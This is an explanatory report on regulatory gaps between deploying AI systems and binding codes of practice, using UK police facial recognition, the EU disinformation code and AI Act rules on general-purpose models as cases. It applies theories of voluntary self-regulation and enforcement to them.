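# What happens in the years between AI deployment and binding codes of practice

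## The interim period and the tools used in it

The interim period of a technology is the time between its first use on the public and the date on which an authority can enforce rules written for it. Artificial intelligence systems almost always go through one, because a police force or a company can adopt a new system in months, while a parliament needs years to consult, draft, vote and set up a regulator. General statutes on data protection, human rights, equality and consumer protection apply to a new system from its first day. Regulators, companies and litigants use these statutes, or voluntary commitments, as partial substitutes for the missing rules.

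Three cases have run long enough to leave a record. Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition (LFR) for about a decade. This software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. In the European Union, large online platforms dealt with disinformation under a voluntary code for years before the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on such platforms, gave that code some legal weight. The newest case is general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. They include frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, for which binding rules are missing or very new.

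### Three dates and the gaps between them

The interim period runs from an AI system's first public use to the first day a binding code of practice is enforceable. The date when an official body first called for or promised specific rules is also worth recording, because ignorance may explain delay before that date but not after it.

| Case | First public use | First official call or promise | First day of enforceability | Years from use to call | Years from use to enforceability |
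|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police LFR, England and Wales | August 2016 | October 2019 | None by December 2026 | 3.2 | 10.3 so far |
| Disinformation on platforms, EU | 2006 | 2018 | July 2025 | About 12 | About 19 |
| General-purpose AI models, EU | November 2022 | April 2021 | August 2026 | Call came 1.6 years before use | 3.7 |

The dates for LFR come mostly from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its investigation report (ICO, 2019) puts the first deployment by London's Metropolitan Police at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. The ICO called for rules in *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019), which asked the government for "a statutory and binding code of practice". Seven years and four days later, the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, promised a legal code "that all forces must abide by" in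 *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The code has not yet been written. Ministers intend to draft it in consultation with a watchdog that has not yet been set up, and the bill expected to carry the legislation had not reached Parliament by mid-November 2026. The row therefore has no end date, and its gap is still growing.

Choosing a different start date changes the figure considerably. The Register's *Notting Hill Carnival spycams* (2016) reports that Leicestershire Police tried the technology at the Download music festival in 2015, and counting from then would add a year. If trials are excluded, the count could start in January 2020, when the Metropolitan Police announced a move to routine operational use, which gives just under seven years. There is good reason to include the trials because, as the ICO pointed out, they were live deployments on real people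 and data protection law applied to them in full.

The end date is also open to dispute, because a statutory code for surveillance cameras already exists. The current version took effect on 12 January 2022, according to the Home Office's *Update to surveillance camera code*. If that code counts as the rules for LFR, the interim period is 5.4 years. However, the code covers surveillance cameras in general and has weak legal consequences, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) still found no primary legislation specific to facial recognition in 2026. Scotland is a separate case because it has had a statutory code on biometrics since November 2022, as Computer Weekly reported, and its police do not use LFR.

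Even the middle date could be set differently. Before the ICO published its opinion, a House of Commons committee had called for police to suspend LFR until Parliament legislated. Eleven months before it promised a code, the Home Office had also committed itself to legislation, in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

The interim period in the platform row varies more than any other with the choice of start and end dates. It starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public and few officials thought of online disinformation as something to regulate. Starting from the voluntary code of 2018 instead shortens the period to about seven years. Ending it in August 2023, when the DSA's own duties began to bind the largest platforms, shortens it by roughly two more years.

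The interim period for general-purpose models starts with the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act nineteen months earlier, but legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later, during the negotiations. The duties on providers began to apply in August 2025, 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI opened its earlier model GPT-3 to outside developers, to the start of enforcement would make the period about six years. That is longer than the LFR period if the 2022 camera code is accepted as its end point. Comparisons of how quickly different fields got their rules are therefore of little use unless they state the dates used.

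### How live facial recognition works

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for, mainly from custody photographs. The software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. Cameras on a van or a pole then film everyone within range, and the software makes a template of each face and compares it with those on the watchlist. Every comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. As the Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a low threshold produces many false alerts, which match the wrong person, while a high one lets people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let the user change it; some British forces use 0.6 on a scale from 0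 to 1, according to POST. After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures, and officers nearby may then speak to the person, search them or arrest them. If there is no match, the software deletes the face image and the template at once. ICO staff observed a deployment in Romford in January 2019, where a watchlist of 2,500 people led to ten alerts and two arrests.

The technology determines few of the choices in this sequence. South Wales Police's watchlists have included people wanted on warrants and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, includes missing people among those a force may list, but the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) leaves them out at the start of that force's pilot. Someone also has to decide where the van stands, for how long, and how many passers-by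 it is reasonable to scan to find one suspect. The number scanned matters because nearly everyone the cameras scan is of no interest to the police. According to the Court of Appeal, South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. Forces across England and Wales scanned 4.6 million in 2024 alone. Until a code written for LFR governs these decisions, any limits on them have to come from other sources.

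### Where each tool gets its force

Some interim tools get their force from existing law. One is a regulator's opinion, a published statement of how existing law applies to something new. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner issue opinions to government, other bodies and the public, on request or unprompted. These opinions create no duty. The Information Commissioner's Office said its opinion could form a basis for its approach to enforcement, and reserved the right to change its view. A police force that disregards the opinion breaks the law only if it also breaks the Act, so the opinion's effect depends largely on how ready the regulator is to use its other powers.

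Guidance works in a similar way but is more practical, and often comes from a professional body. For LFR, the main text is the national guidance of the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. Individual forces then write their own policies, and British Transport Police say the College requires theirs. Once published, such documents carry more legal weight than they seem to, because an English court can hold a public body to its own published policy unless the body has good reason to depart from it.

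In a lawsuit under existing law, the claimant asks a court to apply a general statute to a system its drafters did not anticipate. Lawsuits against public bodies usually take the form of judicial review, in which the court examines whether the body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. Edward Bridges, the Cardiff campaigner who brought the case against South Wales Police, relied on the right to private life, data protection law and the duty of public bodies to consider equality. Claimants suing a company turn to negligence, copyright or consumer law. A lawsuit is the only interim tool that can lead to an order the defendant must obey, but it is slow and requires a claimant with a grievance and the money to pursue it. Bridges complained of deployments in December 2017 and March 2018, and the Court of Appeal gave judgment in August 2020.

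A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no authority can enforce as such, for example an AI developer's pledge to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. In a voluntary code, several companies sign up to the same text, as platforms did with the EU's disinformation code in 2018. Their reasons to comply are concern for their reputation and, often, the hope that good conduct will make legislation unnecessary. A promise that misleads customers may breach consumer protection rules, but the offence is then deceiving customers rather than breaking the promise.

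A statutory code is made under an Act of Parliament, which defines the code's legal effect. A DSA code of conduct is a hybrid. Platforms choose whether to join, but independent auditors then check whether they keep their commitments, and the European Commission can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether they have met the DSA's binding duties. The EU's disinformation code became a DSA code of conduct in July 2025. The name "code of practice" does not indicate a code's legal status, since it has been used for both the statutory British surveillance camera code and the EU's voluntary 2018 disinformation code.

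### Degrees of "binding"

Statutory codes also differ in legal force, though the word "binding" obscures most of the difference. The strongest impose rules whose breach is itself unlawful. Under one such rule in the Data Protection Act, an organisation must assess the risk to people's rights before it uses personal data in a way likely to put those rights at high risk. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) proposed codes of this strength for facial recognition, to which the police would "have a duty to adhere". Under the plans of November 2026, the new watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

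A duty to "have regard" to a code is weaker than a duty to follow it. Police forces now have this duty towards the surveillance camera code, under section 33 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. A force acts unlawfully if it ignores the code when making a decision, but it may depart from the code for good reason after considering it seriously.

"Comply or explain" keeps that freedom but makes its use public. The standard British example is the Corporate Governance Code, under which a listed company either follows each provision or publishes its reasons for not doing so. Under a similar rule in the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models that does not follow the EU's code of practice has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. How well this works depends on who reads the explanations and what they can do about a poor one.

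A code has the least force when it matters only as evidence. Under *Effect of code*, breaching the surveillance camera code does not by itself make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings, but if proceedings arise on other grounds, either side can put the code before the court. This code therefore combines two degrees of force. That explains why the ICO asked in 2019 for a statutory and binding code when police LFR already fell under a statutory one. It also leaves the strength of the promised code uncertain until there is a text. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked which safeguards the government would put in the Act and which it would leave to the code.

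### Evidence without a comparison

Several kinds of evidence help in assessing what these tools achieve. Theories of regulation predict when a company or public body will restrain itself without being forced to. The official record of opinions, orders and government replies documents what the authorities asked for and what they got, and court judgments establish what the law already required. Field measurements cover how a system performed in use, and surveys cover what the public thought of it. Audits compare promises with conduct, before-and-after comparisons examine what changed once duties became enforceable, and incident reports describe what happened when something went wrong and who had the power to respond.

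Even simple official counts can disagree. In a consultation paper published on 4 December 2025, the Home Office reported that ten police forces had used live facial recognition (LFR). In a factsheet published the same day, it reported that thirteen had used it or were using it.

Nobody can observe the same years without the interim tool, which limits all the empirical evidence. The ICO investigated two forces in 2019, and by March 2026 thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using LFR. The regulator's opinion may have failed to slow the technology's spread, or forces might have adopted it sooner and with less care without the opinion. The growth figures fit both explanations equally well. Claims about the technology itself have the same weakness. In its report on the fixed cameras that police piloted in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, the Home Office cited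 a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. It gave no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the cameras may have caused the fall, or it may have been part of a wider decline.

Comparing places helps only a little. Neither Scottish police, who have a statutory biometrics code, nor Northern Ireland's police use live facial recognition, so the code may not be what kept the technology out of Scotland. Better comparisons come from cases in which a rule took effect on a known date for some companies and not others, or an auditor measured compliance with the same promise more than once.

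## Theories of why interim measures succeed or fail

### Acting early and acting late

Governments often rely on interim tools because they do not yet know enough to write a rule. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government could easily change a technology's course early in its life, but nobody can yet foresee the harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and users depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in full in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

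Collingridge also proposed ways round the dilemma. For any decision, he asked how much it would cost to correct if it proved mistaken, and called this the control cost. He favoured options with low fixed costs, many small units rather than a few large ones, and several competing technologies rather than one. He saw long lead times and specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a society would struggle to reverse its decision later. Forecasts could make matters worse by encouraging the demand they predicted. When planners build power stations for the demand they expect, consumers get used to plentiful electricity and demand grows as forecast.

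On this view, a government that acts early should choose measures that it can tighten, loosen or withdraw as it learns. A government that waits should monitor the technology and keep alternatives available, because dependence grows in the meantime. Regulators' opinions and voluntary commitments suit early action, since their authors can revise them without going to a parliament. They do much less to limit dependence, because a company's promise to test a product does not stop its customers from building their work around it.

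The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concluded that the strongest version of the dilemma is wrong. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, emits known pollutants, which regulators can limit without fully understanding the engine. They usually act late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they catch up. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the causes of rare disasters are hard to predict, but technically competent organisations run the systems and almost nobody opposes strict control, so engineers can build precaution into the equipment and the training. Parson conceded that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short a test.

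Control was slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from products already in mass use, as with ozone-destroying chemicals. Parson expected similar trouble with versatile tools whose risks depend on how people use them, and with loose groups of technologies that share one name, including artificial intelligence. His remedy resembles Collingridge's but is politically awkward, because authorities would have to impose controls before knowing which ones are right, and technical experts would make some decisions that now belong to elected bodies.

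Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for giving little guidance on how people affected by a technology could gain influence over it. Collingridge's dilemma also does not explain why a company would restrain itself while the government is still learning about the technology.

### The threat of legislation

Political scientists have argued that companies restrain themselves when they expect legislation otherwise. Scholars call this regulating in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to impose rules. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to European industry in 2008 and treated a credible threat of legislation as a necessary condition. If companies think that legislators are bluffing, or are too divided to pass anything, they have little reason to spend money on self-regulation.

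However, a credible threat of legislation may not be enough to improve self-regulation. In a discussion paper for the London School of Economics, Meyer studied European self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission suddenly made a very credible threat to legislate, and public authorities had comparatively strong control over the industry's own rule-making. According to the theory, self-regulation should have improved under these conditions, but Meyer found that the threat was counterproductive.

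*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how firms respond to the threat of regulation. Consumers in the model would like stricter rules but would have to bear the cost of a political campaign to get them. Firms can adopt some voluntary restraint first. The more they concede, the less consumers stand to gain from campaigning, and once that gain falls below the cost of a campaign, consumers don't campaign and no law follows. The firms' restraint makes consumers better off even if they campaign anyway, whereas in standard models of competition a firm deters a rival by making entry to its market less attractive.

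A simplified illustration, with invented figures, shows when a firm will volunteer. A rule would cost the firm M = 100. A voluntary step would cost it V = 30 and cut the probability of the rule from p to q. The expected saving is (p − q)M, so the firm acts if

V < (p − q)M.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, it saves 40 and takes the step. If public attention fades and p drops to 0.3 while q stays at 0.2, it saves only 10 and does not take the step.

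A firm's incentive to volunteer depends on how far it can lower the probability of legislation. If that probability is 0.9 whether or not the firm volunteers (p = q = 0.9), the threat is credible but the firm has no reason to volunteer. A credible threat can fail in this way, although the freight industry may have had other reasons for not volunteering.

The calculation also changes when many firms share one reputation. Suppose ten identical firms face the same rule, and each firm that takes part lowers the rule's probability by 0.04. If all ten take part, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and each firm saves 40 for an outlay of 30. But a single firm's participation saves it only 4, so it does better to let the other nine pay. All ten reason the same way, so none of them volunteers. An industry can avoid this if one or two firms are large enough to gain from acting alone, or if someone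 can punish firms that don't take part.

### When forestalling a law is good for the public

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, a firm that heads off a law through voluntary restraint leaves both itself and consumers better off. The firm volunteers only if that is cheaper than the alternative. Consumers see the restraint and can still campaign for a law, so if they don't, they must prefer the restraint to a campaign. The restraint would have improved their position even if they had campaigned, so they are also better off than if they had campaigned against a firm that had done nothing.

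This result depends on consumers knowing what they have been given. Suppose instead that they take the firm's word for it. In the illustration, let the rule bring benefits worth 200 to the public at its cost of 100, and let the voluntary step bring benefits of b at its cost of 30. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the step changes total welfare by (b − 30) − 0.4 × (200 − 100), which is positive only if b is more than 70. A step worth 40 leaves society 30 worse off, but the firm takes it anyway because it still saves 40 by spending 30. Without outside checks on voluntary promises, a weak promise can therefore displace a good law even if the firm keeps it.

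*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models schemes in which the state gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. In the model, these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. If Lyon is right, the fair comparison is with no measure at all, and a scheme may be worth having even if it works less well than a tax would.

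Maxwell and colleagues also tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases as membership rose. The proxy is loose because people who join such groups may also boycott polluters. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary cuts, including avoiding future liability, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging stricter standards that would hurt competitors more. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, 2003) raises the possibility that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, in which case cutting it pays for itself and a firm would do so without any threat.

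### The enforcement pyramid

These models concern whether a firm will volunteer, but a regulator also has to deal with firms that break their promises. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that regulators should respond to how a firm behaves rather than rely consistently on either persuasion or punishment. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because it is used most. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to harsher measures, for example a warning, then a fine, and at the top the loss of a licence. When the firm complies, the regulator moves back down. This is tit-for-tat, a strategy "that is provokable but forgiving".

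A second pyramid applies the same idea to how a whole industry is regulated. Self-regulation is at the bottom and detailed government rules are higher up. Between them is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to.

The least obvious part of the argument is that regulators need to escalate less often when the sanction at the top of the pyramid is harsher. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), had already argued that regulators can rely on persuasion when they have severe sanctions available, provided that they also have a range of milder ones. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a company cannot credibly threaten to use it over a late report.

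In an interim period, the regulator can use persuasion, the base of the pyramid, and perhaps some middle steps borrowed from general statutes, but the top step designed for the technology does not exist yet. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, persuasion should work less well without that top step, even on firms that have never needed punishing. Braithwaite's list of supporting studies includes a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but research on deterring crime presupposes a law that companies can break, so it offers little direct evidence on regulators who are still waiting for one.

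The threat a regulator poses also depends on how much it uses its legal powers. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had dropped to 27% of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they rose to 30% above the 1977 level in 1984. Companies faced very different risks under the same Act within two years. Escalation also requires staff whom the regulator can move to where problems arise, and Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department too inflexible to do this. When regulators cooperate closely with an industry, officials may come to share its point of view. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving citizens' groups a formal role in overseeing both sides.

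### A voluntary programme without sanctions

The American chemical industry regulated itself through something close to an enforcement pyramid without the severe sanctions at the top. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. According to Nash, who studied such codes across several industries, trade associations impose them where citizens and government think an industry lacks self-control. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

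Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how far they should cut emissions. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the programme, the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

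King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the industry. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so a small paint factory could be compared fairly with a large maker of synthetic fibres.

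Companies that joined polluted more than others of the same size and sector, and tended to be in more polluting sectors. In the main analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. This small difference lost statistical significance in a stricter model that removed fixed differences between firms, but that model relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. No version of the analysis showed that membership sped up improvement.

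Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry did, however, fall by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved at much the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care helped non-members improve, which makes the programme look worse when members are compared with non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured toxic releases, but the codes also covered matters such as accidents and transport.

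The reason dirty firms joined is less clear. They may have wanted a defence against accusations of negligence, since members could point to their compliance with an accepted standard. They may equally have joined because they had the most to learn from better-run companies. But members did not catch up, as they should have if learning had been the main effect, and dirty firms did not rush to join the programme after 1990.

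An industry spokesman responded in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. These changes came after the years King and Lenox had studied, so they do not alter the result. King later took some credit for them in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, citing a federal report that said the research had played a direct role in the programme's reform.

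King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another's safety. An earlier study had judged the institute highly successful. It could pass its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The contrast is consistent with the enforcement pyramid but cannot prove it, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them.

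### Four predictions

The theories lead to four predictions about interim periods, and evidence could contradict each of them.

1. Companies promise less when the threat of law recedes. In the illustration, the firm stops volunteering when p falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If promises survive unchanged after a threat has gone, then reputation, customers or plain profit explains them better.

2. Weak performers join voluntary schemes for cover. Members should start out worse than comparable outsiders and improve no faster, as in Responsible Care. A scheme that attracts mainly the best performers, or whose laggards quickly catch up, would count against this.

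3. Companies trim their promises before these become enforceable. An ambitious promise costs little while nobody can penalise a breach. Once a breach can lead to a fine, a company has reason to narrow or withdraw whatever it doubts it can deliver. The cuts should therefore come shortly before the duty begins, and should fall on the most expensive commitments.

4. Early voluntary rules supply the text of later law. Legislators who lack knowledge of a new technology, as Collingridge expected them to, will borrow from people who have it. Ayres and Braithwaite give a precedent in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute for American business law, whose drafters set out to write the best commercial practice into it. Companies that expect such borrowing have a reason to shape the voluntary text to suit themselves. The prediction fails if legislators start afresh, or if they keep the headings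 and change the obligations.

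## What regulators' opinions and orders changed

### The first opinion and its tests

On 31 October 2019, the Information Commissioner issued the first opinion under section 116 and Schedule 13 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allow opinions on any issue related to the protection of personal data. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's Opinion* (2019), numbered 2019/01, covered police use of live facial recognition (LFR). It followed a seventeen-month investigation of South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. Such an investigation normally ends with recommendations to the organisations concerned, but the ICO issued an opinion because it thought its advice was relevant to every force considering the technology.

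The opinion mainly concerns people the police are not looking for. The Act gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and the ICO took this to cover every face the software scans, even if there is no match and the system deletes the template within moments. Passers-by are very unlikely to be able to give valid consent. Without it, a force must show that the scanning is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement and meets a condition in Schedule 8 to the Act. It must also have a policy document explaining how it complies and how long it keeps the data. The scanning also needs a clear and foreseeable basis in law. The ICO accepted that the police's common law power to prevent and detect crime could form part of that basis, but thought the law as a whole could be clearer.

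Strict necessity is a higher standard than ordinary necessity. A police force has to explain why less intrusive methods would not work, and why finding the people on the watchlist justifies scanning everyone else. The ICO thought a force could probably meet this test when looking for a known terrorist suspect in a specific area, but was much less likely to meet it when scanning thousands of people to find a few minor suspects. Shoplifting might count for more if it was part of organised crime, but the force would have to make that argument in each case. The same test applied to each image on the watchlist, and the ICO had "significant concerns" about custody photographs that the police should already have deleted.

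The ICO also wanted better evidence that the technology worked. A force should be able to point to a benefit to the public, such as the conviction of a serious offender. The ICO did not accept the number of arrests or the ratio of correct to false alerts as sufficient proof.

The ICO told police forces to limit the size of their watchlists but gave no maximum. The four deployments its staff had observed used lists of between 306 and 2,500 people, and a force could not tell from the opinion whether 2,500 was too many. Each force also had to set its own baseline for false alerts. Two forces could therefore apply the test in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The ICO expected this to happen more often as the technology spread, which was one of its main reasons for requesting a statutory code.

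### What the opinion could not compel

Some of the ICO's advice restated existing duties. A force was already legally required to assess the risks before using LFR, and to consult the ICO before going ahead if it found a high risk that it could not reduce. Other advice, such as updating the assessment before every deployment, was the ICO's own view of good compliance. The ICO addressed its call for a code to ministers, who had no duty to act on it.

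The ICO had a stronger power under the same Act, the enforcement notice, which orders an organisation to stop unlawful processing, but it did not issue one to either force. A probable reason is that the High Court had ruled in favour of South Wales Police eight weeks earlier, in the case brought by Edward Bridges. The ICO had intervened in that case to argue that the force had not shown why it rejected less intrusive methods, had not targeted its deployments and had not properly justified their locations. The court found that the two deployments in question were strictly necessary, so an enforcement notice based on the same arguments would have been hard to defend. The ICO accepted the ruling but urged the police to meet a higher standard than the court had required.

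On 24 January 2020, twelve weeks after the opinion, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would start using LFR operationally. The ICO responded the same day, saying that the force had built the ICO's advice into its plans and repeating its call for a binding code. The opinion had accepted that targeted, intelligence-led use could be lawful, so a force could follow the advice while expanding its use of LFR.

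The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw the existing camera code, had meanwhile offered ministers an easier option. The Commissioner replied to the ICO within a day in a blog post, *Regulating law enforcement use of automatic facial recognition* (2019). The Home Office was already revising the camera code, the Commissioner said, so an updated version could be the statutory code the ICO wanted, and "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". The two regulators agreed that police should not treat the High Court's ruling as general permission, but they disagreed publicly about the remedy.

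Ministers in effect took the easier option when they revised the camera code in January 2022. They added a short passage on LFR, telling forces to publish the categories of people they put on watchlists and their criteria for choosing where to deploy. The College of Policing followed with national guidance in March 2022. The Court of Appeal had already ruled that South Wales Police's policies left too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. The new passage covers those same two points, so the judgment probably influenced it more than the opinion did.

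In June 2021, the ICO issued a second opinion, on the use of LFR in public places by companies and by public bodies outside law enforcement. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, reported that none of the organisations in the ICO's completed investigations could fully justify their use of the technology, and that all of them had stopped or decided not to go ahead. The regulator seems to have had more influence over companies than over the police, but these organisations were under investigation and could have faced fines. A company can also drop a marketing trial more easily than a police force can drop a method of finding suspects. Their withdrawal did not keep LFR out of the private sector. By February 2026, facial recognition had "proliferated" among both police and private users without specific legislation, according to *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use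 of FRT* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance.

In August 2025 the ICO published the results of an audit of how South Wales and Gwent police use the technology, with recommendations. An audit can establish whether a force follows its own procedures, which an opinion cannot. But audit recommendations, like opinions, create no duty of their own.

### The consultation and the government's response

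The government changed its position in July 2025, when Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced a legal framework for police facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. The Home Office ran a consultation from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Its consultation paper, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, promised a response within 12 weeks, or by early May. The Home Office published the response on 4 November, about six months late. The consultation received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

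While the law was pending, the government cited it in response to requests for smaller steps. In May 2026 an MP or peer asked the Home Office whether it would get every force to publish consistent data on its use of LFR. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, replied that the coming Police Reform Bill would give "due consideration to reporting and transparency", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The Home Office could have asked forces for these figures without new legislation.

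The response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), proposes a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, with specific powers and obligations for those allowed to use the technology. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Besides the promised police code, the Home Office plans a separate code for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime.

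The business code partly meets an objection to the consultation. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, Page criticised the Home Office for asking only about law enforcement, and argued that police and private cameras in public spaces should meet consistent standards. The government has promised consistency between the two sectors but kept separate codes. It has not yet explained who would enforce the business code.

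The watchdog's powers may also be less of an advance than they appear. It would have to ask a court for an injunction against a force, whereas the ICO can already issue an enforcement notice without first going to court, although the recipient can appeal. If the new framework is stronger, it will be mainly because the watchdog has specific rules to enforce. The ICO made a similar point in its own submission, asking for "a greater level of specificity" in the legislation so that all the regulators involved could rely on the same provisions, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO also insisted that data protection law remain central.

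### How much of the opinion survived

Several of the ICO's ideas from 2019 reappear in the announcement of November 2026, some of them in weaker form.

| Subject | ICO opinion, October 2019 | Home Office announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to deploy | Easier to justify with specific intelligence that suspects are likely to be at a certain place and time | Only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area |
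| Seriousness of offence | Minor offences much less likely to justify LFR | No minimum stated |
| Bias | Equality assessment, reviewed regularly | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender or race |
| Code | Statutory and binding, "at the earliest opportunity" | A legal code that all forces must follow, written after consulting the new watchdog |

The first row matters most in practice. Officers in a large city centre could nearly always believe that some wanted person might be nearby, but few deployments would rest on intelligence that a particular suspect was likely to come. The proposed test on bias, however, is stricter than the ICO's because it requires independent testing.

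The similarities suggest that early, non-binding texts can supply the vocabulary of later law, as theories of regulation predict. But the ICO may not have been the source. Its investigation report records that, before the opinion, the Metropolitan Police listed a "robust, proportionate and intelligence-initiated approach" to pursuing offenders among its aims for LFR. The Home Office now wants use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The regulator may have taken the phrase from the police, or both may have used ordinary police language.

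A Court of Appeal judgment, a change of government, years of campaigning and a large increase in police use all came between the opinion and the promise of a code. Any of these could have persuaded ministers, so the order of events does not establish why the government acted. The published documents do not show how much weight ministers gave to each, though internal advice to them might. The record does show that the ICO identified the problem early.

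William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, reported in November 2026 that practice in recent LFR deployments differed between forces, which also supports one of the ICO's predictions. He gave no details, so the differences may be minor, but more than four years of national guidance had not made practice uniform.

### Webster's questions and the missing bill

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the government's plans but listed seven matters on which they lack detail. Webster asked what would go in the Act and what in the code, and how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. The ICO left that second question open in 2019. The other questions were who would judge whether a given application works and is acceptable, what meaningful oversight would involve in practice, how national technical and operational standards would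 emerge, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

The answers depend largely on a bill that ministers had not yet introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) invited evidence on technology in policing, with a deadline of 3 February. The committee asked what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. It referred to the proposals in the government's January 2026 white paper on police reform but did not mention a bill.

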